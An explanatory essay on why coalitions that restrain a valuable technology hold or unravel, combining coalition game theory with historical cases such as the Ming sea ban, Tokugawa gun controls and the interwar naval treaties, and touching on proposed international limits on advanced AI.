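# How stable are coalitions for restraining a valuable technology, and how fragmentation undermines them

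## Why states join a restraint coalition and why they leave it

A restraint coalition is a group of states or firms that agree not to build, sell or use a technology that each of them could profit from. Governments have formed such coalitions over battleships, landmines, nuclear equipment, refrigerant chemicals and, most recently, advanced computer chips and the AI systems that run on them. Some lasted for decades and others collapsed. Members usually had good reasons to join, because a state benefits from its rivals' restraint even when its own restraint leaves it poorer or weaker. But no world government enforces these agreements, so a coalition lasts only as long as its members prefer to stay in it.

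Both members and outsiders can weaken a coalition. A member defects when it breaks the agreed limit, openly or in secret, while the others keep to it. An outsider is a state or firm that has not joined but can affect the outcome. It may be an ally, a neutral party or a rival, and it may benefit from the coalition without sharing any of the burden.

### From cartels to treaties

The usual analysis of why members join or leave a coalition began with price-fixing. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and cut their output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without cutting their output, so they earn more than members, whatever the cartel's size. The economist George Stigler had already remarked that the promoter of a merger can expect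 from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

A cartel can last if a member's exit would lower the price so much that the member would earn less outside than inside. A coalition is internally stable when no member gains by leaving, given what the others then do, and externally stable when no outsider gains by joining. If in(k) is a member's profit and out(k) is an outsider's profit when the coalition has k firms, internal stability requires out(k − 1) ≤ in(k), and external stability requires in(k + 1) ≤ out(k).

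d’Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable cartel exists whenever the number of firms is finite. It may be tiny. In their worked example it has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four thousand. And where firms are so many and so small that one departure leaves the price where it was, no cartel is stable at all. What counts is how much difference a single exit makes.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied this reasoning to treaties on shared natural resources, which no third party can enforce. In both of his models, when many states share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than they would achieve without one. An article on VoxEU, a site for economic research, describes the predicted agreements as either "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

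*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) uses a simple model to compare what a state gets from staying in a coalition with what it gets from leaving. Each further unit of restraint costs a state more than the last, and members choose the level that serves them jointly. Each member therefore does more as the coalition grows, because more partners benefit. In suitable units, a member of a coalition of m states gets (m − 1)²/2. A state that leaves gets (m − 1)(m − 2), because the others continue with only somewhat less effort. With three members, both payoffs are 2, but with four, staying yields 4.5 and leaving yields 6. So at most three states join, whatever the cost or value of restraint. Real treaties often have far more members, which suggests either that they require little or that their members use mechanisms the model leaves out.

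### Ten states

In an invented example, each of ten states can restrain itself by giving up 10 units of value, and its restraint gives every state, itself included, 3 units. A state acting alone would give up 10 to gain 3, so none does. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 30 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 20 each and 200 in total. *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) sets out the general model.

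Three states gain nothing by forming a coalition, since each would give up 10 for a benefit of 9. Four states do gain, because each gives up 10 for a benefit of 12. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then be giving up 10 for 9 and would quit too, so the leaver would end with nothing instead of 2. In a coalition of five, each member gets 15 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 5. A member that leaves gets 12 without giving anything up, because the remaining four still gain by continuing. In any larger coalition, a member also gains 7 by leaving. An outsider has no reason to become the fifth member, since its net gain would fall from 12 to 5.

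The only stable coalition therefore has four members. Each member gets 2 and each of the six outsiders gets 12, for a total of 80 out of a possible 200.

In this model, the number of states in a stable coalition is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up to a whole number, so 10/3 gives four. This number does not depend on how many states share the problem. With 200 states and the same costs and benefits, four would still join, and total welfare would be 2 per cent of what full restraint would bring, compared with 40 per cent in the world of ten. This helps explain why treaties achieve so little when many states are involved. If the benefit in the ten-state world falls from 3 to 1.1, all ten join, but each is better off by only 1. Barrett claimed that cooperation is greatest where states need it least, and McEvoy and Stranlund confirm this in their model.

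So far we have assumed that a state considering exit looks only one step ahead. Harstad describes a line of work on farsighted states, which expect others to follow them out. Under that assumption, the ten states have a second stable coalition size, eight. A member of a coalition of eight gets 14. If its exit led others to leave until only four members remained, it would get 12, so it stays. A coalition of all ten is still unstable, because exits would stop at eight members and the first state to leave would get 24. Fear of prompting further exits can therefore hold together a coalition that states would otherwise leave for immediate gain, though perhaps not one that includes every state.

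### Penalties, and a bloc that splits

Members can also penalize states that stay out. Suppose each member inflicts a loss of 1 on every outsider, for instance by refusing to trade with it. In a coalition of all ten states, each member still gets 20. A state that left would gain 27 from the restraint of the other nine but lose 9 to their penalties, leaving it with 18. Each state therefore does better by staying, and the ten together keep the full 200.

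Whether members stay depends on the size of the bloc. In a bloc of seven, a member gets 11 by staying and 12 by leaving. At eight the two payoffs are equal, and from nine upwards members prefer to stay. Below eight, the bloc shrinks back to the old coalition of four. Economists have studied trade penalties more closely than any other remedy for the small size of stable coalitions. *The potential of trade sanctions to overcome the small coalition paradox*, by Sesmero and Evans, reviews these penalties, and the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals relied on a trade ban of this sort.

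Members may not carry out a threat to cut off trade with a state that leaves. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) present a model in which a trade ban deprives both members and outsiders of the gains from trading with each other. If banning trade with one leaver reduced the payoff of each of the nine remaining states by 1, each would get 16 instead of 17. The nine have reason to impose the ban only if they expect it to bring the leaver back or deter another state from leaving.

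If the ten states split into two blocs of five, and each bloc punishes only its own leavers, each state still gets 20 as long as all ten restrain themselves. But a state that leaves now gets 27 minus four penalties of 1, one from each former partner. Leaving therefore yields 23, more than the 20 from staying, so restraint collapses.

This is the basic harm of fragmentation, the division of those who hold a technology into separate powers or blocs that share neither rules nor penalties. The number of states is unchanged, and so is what each gains and loses by restraint, so the harm comes from the loss of common penalties. If the two blocs agreed to punish each other's leavers, a state considering leaving would again face nine penalties and would stay.

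The unravelling stops after one state leaves each bloc, because each bloc then has four members, and if another left, the remaining three would give up restraint. Eight states continue to restrain themselves, down from ten but still twice as many as in a single bloc without penalties.

### When several agreements beat one

Research on regional and parallel treaties builds on this point. Without any penalties, two separate blocs of four members each are stable side by side.

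| Arrangement among ten states | States restraining themselves | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One bloc, no penalties | 4 | 80 |
| Two blocs, no penalties | 8 | 160 |
| One bloc, penalties on all outsiders | 10 | 200 |
| Two blocs, each penalising only its own leavers | 8 | 152 |

In these totals, penalties are a pure loss to those who suffer them, and the figure of 200 depends on the single bloc having passed its tipping point.

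Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, reached a similar result differently, using a model in which states meet repeatedly and can renegotiate. In it, two agreements could sustain more cooperating parties than one global treaty, and could make some states better off while leaving none worse off. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, reports simulations with a climate model of twelve world regions. With a single agreement that any region could join, no coalition was stable. When members could refuse entry by unanimous vote, the best single agreement raised global welfare from 1,960 billion dollars without cooperation to 2,190 billion. Several agreements under the same rule raised it to 2,452 billion, roughly doubling the gain. Full cooperation would have raised it to 6,031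 billion, so even several agreements missed nearly nine tenths of the possible gain.

The advantage of a second agreement depends on how many states there are and how expensive restraint is. In *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, Osmani and Tol (2006) calculated that with ten states and restraint expensive relative to its benefit, a single agreement had two members. Allowing a second produced one coalition of three and another of two, and total welfare rose by 26 per cent. With a hundred states, the gain shrank to about 1 per cent. Where restraint was cheap and the single coalition already had five members out of ten, the second agreement slightly lowered welfare. According to the VoxEU article, the number of states matters because two small groups can include most of them when there are few, but leave almost all of them uncooperative when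 there are many.

The ten-state example also assumes that each further act of restraint is worth as much as the last. *International environmental agreements with asymmetric countries* (Hagen and Eisenack, 2014) finds that, under this assumption, each bloc decides without regard to the other. Members stay because their own bloc would collapse if they left, and two blocs achieve more restraint than one. If further acts are worth less and less, one bloc's efforts weaken the other's reason to act. Only one agreement then produces any restraint, and the total is the same as under a single treaty. The ten-state model's assumption therefore favors multiple blocs. Taken literally, the model implies that 200 states could reach full restraint through fifty separate pacts of four, which is implausible.

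The models of Osmani and Tol and of Hagen and Eisenack include no penalties on outsiders, and a member stays only because the others would do less if it left. In Hagen and Eisenack's model with constant benefits, the remaining members stop their efforts entirely, while in Osmani and Tol's they only reduce them. A second coalition can be a gain when states can otherwise manage only a small one of this kind, but dividing a large bloc already held together by common penalties is a loss. Much of the disagreement over whether fragmentation hurts comes from assuming different starting points.

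States can also divide the problem by subject instead of by membership. *Contrasting Future Paths for an Evolving Global Climate Regime* argues for loosely coordinated agreements on different aspects of climate change, each with its own means of enforcement, though it grants that one set of overall targets might cost less. Every state could join every agreement, so members would not have to give up their common penalties.

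### When one builder is enough

Partial restraint still helps with pollution, since the air is cleaner if eight states out of ten cut their emissions than if none do. Some technologies may be different, because the danger arises as soon as anyone builds them. The usual candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty against building it, names countries outside the agreement and covert state-backed projects in countries inside it as threats to the scheme. The treaty would fail if even one of these countries or projects built superintelligence.

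The results change if each state gets the benefit of 30 only when all ten restrain themselves, and nothing if even one goes ahead. Several small agreements are then no longer worthwhile, because eight restrained states would bear their costs for no return. But a state that leaves a coalition of ten gets 0 instead of 20, so full restraint is stable without any penalties. Self-interest can therefore favour restraint, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

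However, a world in which no state restrains itself is also stable. No state will give up 10 if it expects another to spoil the result. Suppose each state believes that each of the others will keep its word with some probability, independently of the rest. If only two states can build the technology, restraint is worthwhile once that probability exceeds one third. With ten states, it must exceed about 89 per cent. As more states become able to build the technology, each must trust the others more for restraint to be worthwhile.

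This also assumes that states agree on the danger. According to the Ruhr University Bochum slides, the incentive to free-ride returns when the threshold for a catastrophe is uncertain. A state that does not know where the threshold lies can persuade itself that one more step is safe, and then it has the usual reason to leave restraint to others. Restraint is also not all-or-nothing for every dangerous technology. If restraint by most builders would only delay the danger, but the delay is worth having, the incentives look more like those for reducing pollution.

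A race for advantage makes a coalition less stable. Polluters who stay outside a treaty save money, but they do not usually hope to dominate their neighbours. If the first state to build the forbidden technology expects a military or commercial lead worth 25, in addition to the other payoffs, then leaving the coalition of ten now yields 25, compared with 20 for staying. The lead is possible because the other states hold back, so the more faithfully they keep to the agreement, the more a defector stands to gain.

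*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges agreements that rely on limits built into AI chips by how much they raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. The increase is small if the other states can detect a defection and resume work at once. It may be large if a state can secretly prepare to get around the limits. Much then depends on the response window, the time between when others detect a rush to the forbidden capability and when it is too late to respond. The paper adds that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, since a defector gives up its own safety as well as everyone else's. Whether this outweighs the prize depends on what governments believe about both, and rival governments may disagree.

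### What participation rules, transfers and verification change

One of several devices states have besides penalties is a minimum participation rule, under which an agreement binds no one until enough states have joined. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents such rules as an answer to uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate. A state can join early without the risk of restraining itself for a coalition that never grows. In the ten-state example with penalties, a threshold of nine would mean that the bloc was already past its tipping point when the agreement took effect.

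A threshold can partly substitute for a penalty. If the agreement took effect only when all ten states joined, each state would get 20 by joining and 0 by refusing, even without penalties. But the rule may not be believable, because if one state refused, the other nine would get 17 each by going ahead anyway, and the state holding out might count on their doing so. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why states that expect to be tempted would bind themselves to such a rule. In their model, states set the threshold as part of the game, and they end up with a binding threshold and a coalition of only some of the states. A rule about entry into force also doesn't discourage later exits unless the agreement lapses once membership falls below the threshold.

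Transfers give money, technology or concessions on other issues to states that would otherwise stay out. In the example without penalties, where the stable coalition has four members, all ten states would restrain themselves if the four offered each of the other six a transfer worth 7. Each founder would then have 9.5, up from 2, and each recruit would have 27, the same as it could get by being the only state to stay out. Everyone would be at least as well off as before, but a recruit would get nearly three times as much as a founder. Every state would therefore rather wait for such an offer than make one, so the scheme needs founders who will stay committed while others gain more.

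Transfers help more when states differ. A state that can restrain itself at low cost but gains little from doing so, such as China in the climate model that Finus describes, will not join without compensation. In that model, no single agreement with open membership was stable without transfers. When members shared the gains in proportion to their current emissions, a coalition of the United States, eastern Europe, the energy exporters and China was stable and raised global welfare to 3,418 billion dollars. When they shared the gains equally, only a smaller coalition was stable, and global welfare reached 2,499 billion dollars. No sharing rule made a coalition of all twelve regions stable. Harstad reports that in the wider literature, some models need transfers to produce a large coalition of very unequal states, while in others transfers lead to more emissions.

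Verification lets members check that others keep to the agreement. It addresses secret cheating, which the two stability tests miss because they cover only open exit. In the coalition of four, a member gains nothing by leaving openly, because the other three then abandon restraint too. If it stays and cheats in secret, the other three continue their restraint and the cheat gets 9 instead of 2.

In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, members finance an independent inspectorate that audits at random and fines offenders. In the ten-state example, a cheat saves 10 but forgoes the 3 that its own restraint would have brought it, so the expected fine must be at least 7 to remove the gain. If the largest fine that states will accept is 20, inspectors must catch an offender at least 35 per cent of the time. If inspection costs each member 3, each state in a coalition of four would pay 13 for a benefit of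 12. The smallest worthwhile coalition therefore grows to five members, and total welfare rises from 80 to 85. McEvoy and Stranlund find more generally that costly enforcement narrows the range of problems on which states can agree at all, but the agreements that do form have more members, and under some conditions welfare is higher.

Economists disagree about how hard it is to make members comply. McEvoy and Stranlund quote a later paper by Barrett, which argues that once states can deter others from staying out, enforcing compliance costs nothing. They reply that this follows only if states can observe one another's conduct perfectly and at no cost. Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder to secure than participation, since partners cut their efforts when a state declines to join but keep them up when a member cheats, until they notice. His view seems the safer assumption for a technology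 that a state can develop in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two rival powers on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In the model, the pause can hold if inspections strict enough to discourage cheating do not cost either country more than its benefit from pausing. Two governments that both want a pause may therefore fail to get one because the inspections needed to sustain it would cost one of them more than the pause is worth.

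## Ming ships, Tokugawa guns and divided Europe

The difficulties described so far arise because several parties must agree. An old argument holds that a single authority avoids them. An emperor can order a technology stopped, but on a divided continent a neighbour will take it up. Most writers have used this argument to praise Europe's divisions, though it can also be used to support a single world authority over dangerous inventions. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) quotes the geographer Jared Diamond, who says Europe had dozens or hundreds of competing small states, whereas in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation". Diamond's best-known example is the Ming fleet.

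### The fleet and the sea ban

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The Yongle Emperor, who began the voyages, wanted to draw foreign rulers into tributary relations and display the dynasty's power. Later emperors were reluctant to pay for the voyages, and the court sent no more after 1433.

The ban on private sea trade was a separate policy. The first Ming emperor imposed it in 1371, more than thirty years before Zheng He sailed, to keep coastal rebels from joining forces with pirates. From then on foreign trade was legal only as part of official tribute missions, and a subject who dealt with anyone defying the ban risked execution. In 1433 the court ended its own expensive programme of voyages and kept the ban on private trade, and neither measure was meant to hold back a technology. Short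 retellings often wrongly describe this as China closing seas that had been open.

Giving up the fleet did the court little harm at the time. Ko and colleagues point out that before 1800 every major invasion of China came from the north, where horsemen from the steppe could raid and retreat beyond the reach of any Chinese army. In 1449 Mongol forces captured the emperor. Large ships were no help against them, and for roughly a century no naval power appeared in Chinese waters that could make the court regret its choice.

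The trade ban caused hardship on the coast. In Fujian, where salt spoiled much of the farmland, families had lived from the sea for generations, and many carried on illegally. From 1524 Shuangyu, a port on an island off Zhejiang, served smugglers from China, Japan, Southeast Asia and Portugal. The Ming navy destroyed it in 1548. Armed bands went on raiding the coast, and the raids peaked in 1555. The court called the raiders Japanese pirates, although most were Chinese. In 1567 the court gave way and licensed private trade from Yuegang, an old smuggling harbour in Fujian. The raids had died down by then, but Ming armies had also beaten the raiders in battle, so the dates alone do not show that legal trade brought peace.

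This is an early case of backfilling, in which a defector or an outsider supplies what an authority withholds. Foreign buyers wanted silk and porcelain, and the ban made supplying them more profitable. A single ruler had no partner governments that could defect, but any of his several million subjects could break the ban.

### Guns under the Tokugawa

One of those smugglers, Wang Zhi, helped spread the matchlock, a gun fired by a burning cord. He was a former salt merchant who ran a trading and pirate network stretching from Japan to Thailand. In the usual account, he brought the first Portuguese to Japan in 1543, and the matchlock came with them. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, notes that guns made in Southeast Asia may have arrived earlier, carried by similar traders.

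Japan was then divided into warring domains, whose lords adopted the gun quickly. Smiths in three towns were making copies within two years. By the 1590s, when Japanese armies invaded Korea, gunners made up about 30 per cent of their troops. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his rivals in 1600, and his family then ruled as shoguns, or military governors, until the 1860s.

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms for over two hundred years after 1637 and got rid of almost all their guns. The book appealed to readers who hoped that states might one day give up nuclear weapons. Historians of Japan have since refuted it. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from domain records. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants held more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200.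 In parts of the Kumamoto domain, peasants held 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. After the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, one of the few in which both sides shot to kill, a lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his area. His successor returned them in 1639 because villagers needed them against boar and deer.

Contrary to part of Perrin's explanation, warriors did not despise the gun as dishonourable. Eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 instructional scrolls between 1608 and 1621 alone, according to Galindo García, and from 1620 the shoguns had guns fired in salute at New Year. The historian David L. Howell, another critic of Perrin, treats rural guns as farm tools for most of the period.

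The shogunate did regulate guns. In 1607 it made Nagahama the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder, forbade the smiths there to travel or share their methods, and required them to report sales. Later it paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would have no reason to sell in secret. It also required lords to spend long periods in the capital and to leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched travellers for smuggled weapons.

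These rules did not stop production at first. Smiths at Sakai, another gun-making town, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, so the Nagahama monopoly cannot have been complete. By 1700 output at Sakai had dropped to at most 500 a year. Licensing had tightened by then, and there had been no war for two generations. Perrin was wrong about possession but right that development stopped. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, which needs no burning cord, from 1643, but it remained a curiosity and a diplomatic gift.

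The most interesting restraint was on the use of guns. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not fire on each other. Villagers brought guns to protests to give signals. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to annihilate any village that took up weapons in a dispute over land or water, and it generally forbade lords to shoot at protesters unless the protesters had used guns first. Each side held back on condition that the other did, under an authority that could punish both. This arrangement was much closer to a restraint coalition than the abolition Perrin imagined, and it lasted for most of two centuries while nearly every district had guns.

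### Crossbows, Columbus and Galileo

Europe had no single ruler comparable to the shogun. In the west, the closest thing to a common authority was the Church. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a general assembly under Pope Innocent II, forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians on pain of anathema, but rulers kept hiring crossbowmen. Richard I of England employed them and died of a crossbow wound in 1199, and Genoese crossbowmen fought for France at Crécy in 1346.

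The decree covered the whole of Latin Christendom and no one needed to move, so the episode is a poor example of a ban in one state sending inventors to another, though it is sometimes used as one. The decree failed, in line with the previous section's argument, because the Church had no inspectors and no army to match a king's, and because a ruler who gave up crossbows while his neighbours kept theirs would have been weaker.

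Columbus fits the argument better, although nobody had banned his voyage. John II of Portugal turned him down in about 1485, on the advice of experts who thought he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. Columbus moved to Castile, and his brother looked for backing in England and France. Ferdinand and Isabella agreed to fund him in 1492, even though their own advisers had raised the same objection. The experts were right about the distance, and Columbus survived only because the Americas, which neither he nor the experts knew about, lay in the way.

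He needed just one court to agree. If five courts judge such a proposal independently, and each has a four in five chance of refusing it, the chance that all five refuse is only about one in three. With ten courts, it is about one in nine. Division therefore lets through more ideas, both good and bad, that a cautious ruler would have blocked. Whether that is an advantage depends on how much harm a single bad project can do.

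Galileo's case is the clearest example of evading a ban across a border. The Inquisition condemned him in 1633 and forbade the publication of his works, but in 1638 a printer in Leiden, in the Protestant Dutch Republic, published his *Two New Sciences*.

### How division might drive innovation

Joel Mokyr builds on cases like this in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). European thinkers could leave a hostile ruler or play one patron off against another, and no censor could reach them everywhere. But small states alone would have given each thinker a small audience. Mokyr therefore puts equal weight on the Republic of Letters, the network of correspondence and print through which scholars in different countries read and criticised one another. He argues that Europe needed both its political division and this shared intellectual life.

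Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) starts further back, with the failure of every later ruler to rebuild the Roman Empire. States competed with one another, and inside each state kings had to bargain with nobles, clergy and towns for money. These divisions gave merchants and dissenters some freedom, and Scheidel argues that no one was able to take it away across the whole continent. He thinks modern growth would have been very unlikely had an empire returned.

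*Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012), by the economic historian Philip Hoffman, considers only gunpowder weapons. It treats war as a tournament in which rulers spend money to win a prize and learn to make better weapons by using them. As an invented example, suppose two rulers fight over a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces. If a unit of force costs each ruler 1, each does best to field 25 units and can expect a net gain of 25. If one of them must instead pay 4 per unit because its subjects resist taxation, total forces fall from 50 units to 20, and the weaker ruler's expected gain falls to 4. If raising an army at all costs a further 5, that ruler will not fight, so there is peace and neither ruler learns from war. A country with one overwhelming power is in this position.

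Rulers must also be able to copy each other's improvements. In the Caltech interview *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman says this requires countries to be small and close together. His four conditions are frequent war, heavy spending, reliance on gunpowder over older weapons, and few obstacles to adopting what works. A review in Insight Turkey quotes his conclusion that only western Europe met all four without interruption from 1400.

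Ko and colleagues try to explain why Europe stayed divided. They model a continent as a line, with armies that grow weaker the further they march from their capital. If a severe threat comes from one end only, the state at that end must pay for defence while competing with the state behind it. It goes bankrupt at a level of danger that an empire taxing the whole line could survive. If threats come from both ends, an empire must defend two distant frontiers from one capital, and two states can defend them at lower cost. China faced threats from the steppe to its north, while Europe faced Vikings, Arabs, Magyars and others from several directions. The Chinese record fits the model. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability of political unification.

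They claim fewer benefits from division than the others do. In their model, rival states waste money on armies and tax their people more heavily, and population grows faster under an empire in peacetime. But division made Europe more robust. On admittedly speculative figures, five wars in China before 1750 killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe, because when an empire collapsed, everything collapsed at once.

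### Testing the thesis

Europe was divided for centuries before it gained any visible lead, which suggests that division alone was not enough. It had 61 states in 900 and 114 by 1300, by the count Ko and colleagues use, yet in the Caltech interview Hoffman calls the western Europe of a thousand years ago "hopelessly backward". In his article, Hoffman argues that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans developed gunpowder weapons further than anyone else.

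Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) raises a different difficulty, since it shows that China kept adopting better guns. The founders of the Ming dynasty fought their way to power with guns in the fourteenth century. Chinese armies copied Portuguese cannon in the sixteenth century and newer European designs in the seventeenth, and Andrade argues that they remained formidable by European standards until well into the eighteenth. He dates the decisive gap with Europe to the long peace between about 1760 and the Opium War of 1839. The Qing, who succeeded the Ming, conquered the last great nomadic empire in 1755. Ko and colleagues report that Qing military spending then shrank steadily in real terms until the 1850s, which fits Andrade's dating.

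This evidence weakens Diamond's argument about the despot but fits Hoffman's mechanism fairly well. A unified China improved its weapons while it had dangerous enemies and stopped when it had none. Japan followed the same pattern, but it unified and stopped fighting foreign wars within a few decades of each other, so it is unclear which change mattered more. The evidence supports the claim that weapons improve where rulers face armed rivals. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a single authority can hold back a technology its people badly want, since the Ming court struggled to hold back trade.

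### How the restraint ended

The Ming ban gave way mainly under internal pressure from smugglers, coastal families and the cost of fighting them, though foreign demand made the smuggling profitable. In Japan, the change began with outside force. Reformers had warned since the 1820s that the country needed foreign weapons, and Takashima Shūhan, an official's son from Nagasaki, had imported flintlocks from the Dutch, but the shogunate moved slowly. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate lifted its ban on building large ships that year and signed a treaty in 1854.

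The shogunate now needed the lords' help to defend the coast, but letting them rearm meant loosening the controls that had kept them weak. Galindo García describes a government too feeble to direct the rearmament itself, that had to risk the domains growing too strong for it. Chōshū and Satsuma, two domains whose loyalty the Tokugawa had always doubted, bought modern rifles and ships from Western merchants. In 1866 Chōshū defeated an army that the shogunate had sent to punish it, and by early 1868 the two domains and their allies had overthrown the regime. The shogunate also had modern rifles, and French officers to train its troops, but it could no longer stop its rivals from buying modern weapons.

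## Warships and landmines: arms limits that members left

Half a century after the Tokugawa fell, Japan had the third-largest navy in the world and was racing the United States to build more warships. The navy took nearly a third of Japan's national budget in 1921. Britain was deep in debt from the First World War and could not afford to compete for long. None of the three wanted to pay for the race, but each would stop only if the others did. In November 1921 their delegates met French and Italian delegates in Washington, and in February 1922 all five countries signed a treaty limiting their fleets. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

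In 1997 a much larger group of states banned anti-personnel landmines, which go off when a person steps on them. Five members left in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Japan's main rivals, by contrast, were all in the naval treaty, and Japan left because it wanted a larger share of sea power than the treaty gave it.

### The bargain of 1922

The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) set these totals:

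| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty gave the United States, Britain and Japan a capital ship ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy each at a third of the American figure. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. The five countries abandoned their building programmes, apart from a few ships that the treaty named. They could begin replacing old battleships only after a ten-year pause in building, and only once a ship was twenty years old (Naval Gazing blog, 2018).

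Smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns wider than 8 inches, but each power could build as many as it liked. Submarines had no limits. The other powers left these gaps partly to get France to join. France had first asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships, and accepted half of that after the others agreed not to limit the number of cruisers and submarines.

The treaty also covered sales to outsiders. Before the war, British yards had built battleships for Brazil, Chile and the Ottoman Empire. Now any warship a member built for a non-member had to meet the limits on the member's own ships, and no member could sell or give its warships to a foreign navy. That closed the obvious routes for backfilling. This was easy because the five members owned nearly all the yards that could build a battleship, and the Treaty of Versailles already restricted Germany, the main exception.

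Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American total. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 50 per cent larger than the defender's. At 70 per cent, Japan would face odds of 1.43 to 1, below that threshold, but at 60 per cent the odds would be 1.67 to 1. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted 60 per cent. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return. The United States and Britain also agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without stronger bases there, an American fleet would have to fight far from its docks, which restored some of the safety Japan had lost by accepting the lower ratio. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, defended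 the ratio by saying "it is a treaty to restrict the other parties".

No inspectors checked compliance. The powers told one another the size of each replacement ship and when they laid it down and completed it. The treaty defined a standard way of weighing ships, without fuel, to make the figures comparable. Nobody could hide a battleship, because it took years to build in yards that foreigners could watch. But observers could not tell a ship's weight by looking at it, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a tenth. This cheating gave a navy somewhat better ships but did not alter the balance between fleets.

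### From battleships to cruisers

The upper limit for cruisers soon became the normal size. All five navies built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, since a smaller ship would have been at a disadvantage against cruisers of that size. Japan also designed a carrier, the *Ryūjō*, at about 8,000 tons because carriers under 10,000 tons did not count towards its total.

The United States called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit smaller warships. France and Italy stayed away. Britain wanted about seventy cruisers, most of them small, to guard its trade routes. The United States had few bases abroad, so it wanted fewer, larger cruisers with longer range. The talks failed after six weeks, and in 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers.

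A treaty signed in London in April 1930 closed most of these gaps. Japan got 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Small carriers now counted toward the tonnage limits. The treaty's first article also extended the holiday on replacing capital ships to the end of 1936, according to the text in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* on the naval reference site NavWeaps.

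France and Italy did not accept the new totals, because Italy demanded equality with France and France refused. The other three therefore added an escape clause. If building by a power outside these limits threatened one of them, that member could exceed its total after notifying the other two, who could then increase theirs in proportion. The clause let a member protect itself without leaving the treaty, but an outsider's building could now raise the limits for all three.

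### Japan's notice and Germany's return

Hamaguchi Osachi, Japan's prime minister, accepted the London terms over the objections of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. Officers who opposed the ratios then pushed the treaty's supporters out of senior posts. By 1934 the army had seized Manchuria and Japan had left the League of Nations. In talks that year Japan asked for the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, but both refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice of withdrawal.

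A member had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington Treaty, and could not leave before the end of 1936. One member's notice ended the treaty for all, which made sense because neither Britain nor the United States would limit its fleet while Japan was free to build. The long notice gave the others time to respond before Japan could gain a decisive lead, since a battleship took at least three years to build.

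Whether Japan gained by leaving depended on how much the United States would then build. Yamamoto had thought that Japan would lose a building race. But for most of the treaty period Congress had not paid for a fleet as large as the treaty allowed, and it did not authorise building up to the limits until March 1934. Japanese officers who expected a slow American response therefore had some evidence for it, but they were wrong. In 1941 the Japanese navy estimated that its fleet was about 70 per cent as large as the American one and would be only about 30 per cent as large by 1944. A state that misjudges what the others will do can leave a coalition that it would have done better to stay in.

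Germany, which was outside the bargain, weakened it. Versailles allowed Germany armoured ships of no more than 10,000 tons. In 1929 it laid down the *Deutschland*, nominally of that size, with 11-inch guns that could outshoot any cruiser. France responded with a fast battleship in 1932, Italy with two larger ones in 1934, and France with an even larger one in 1935. These ships were within the French and Italian allowances, but they ended the pause in battleship building in Europe.

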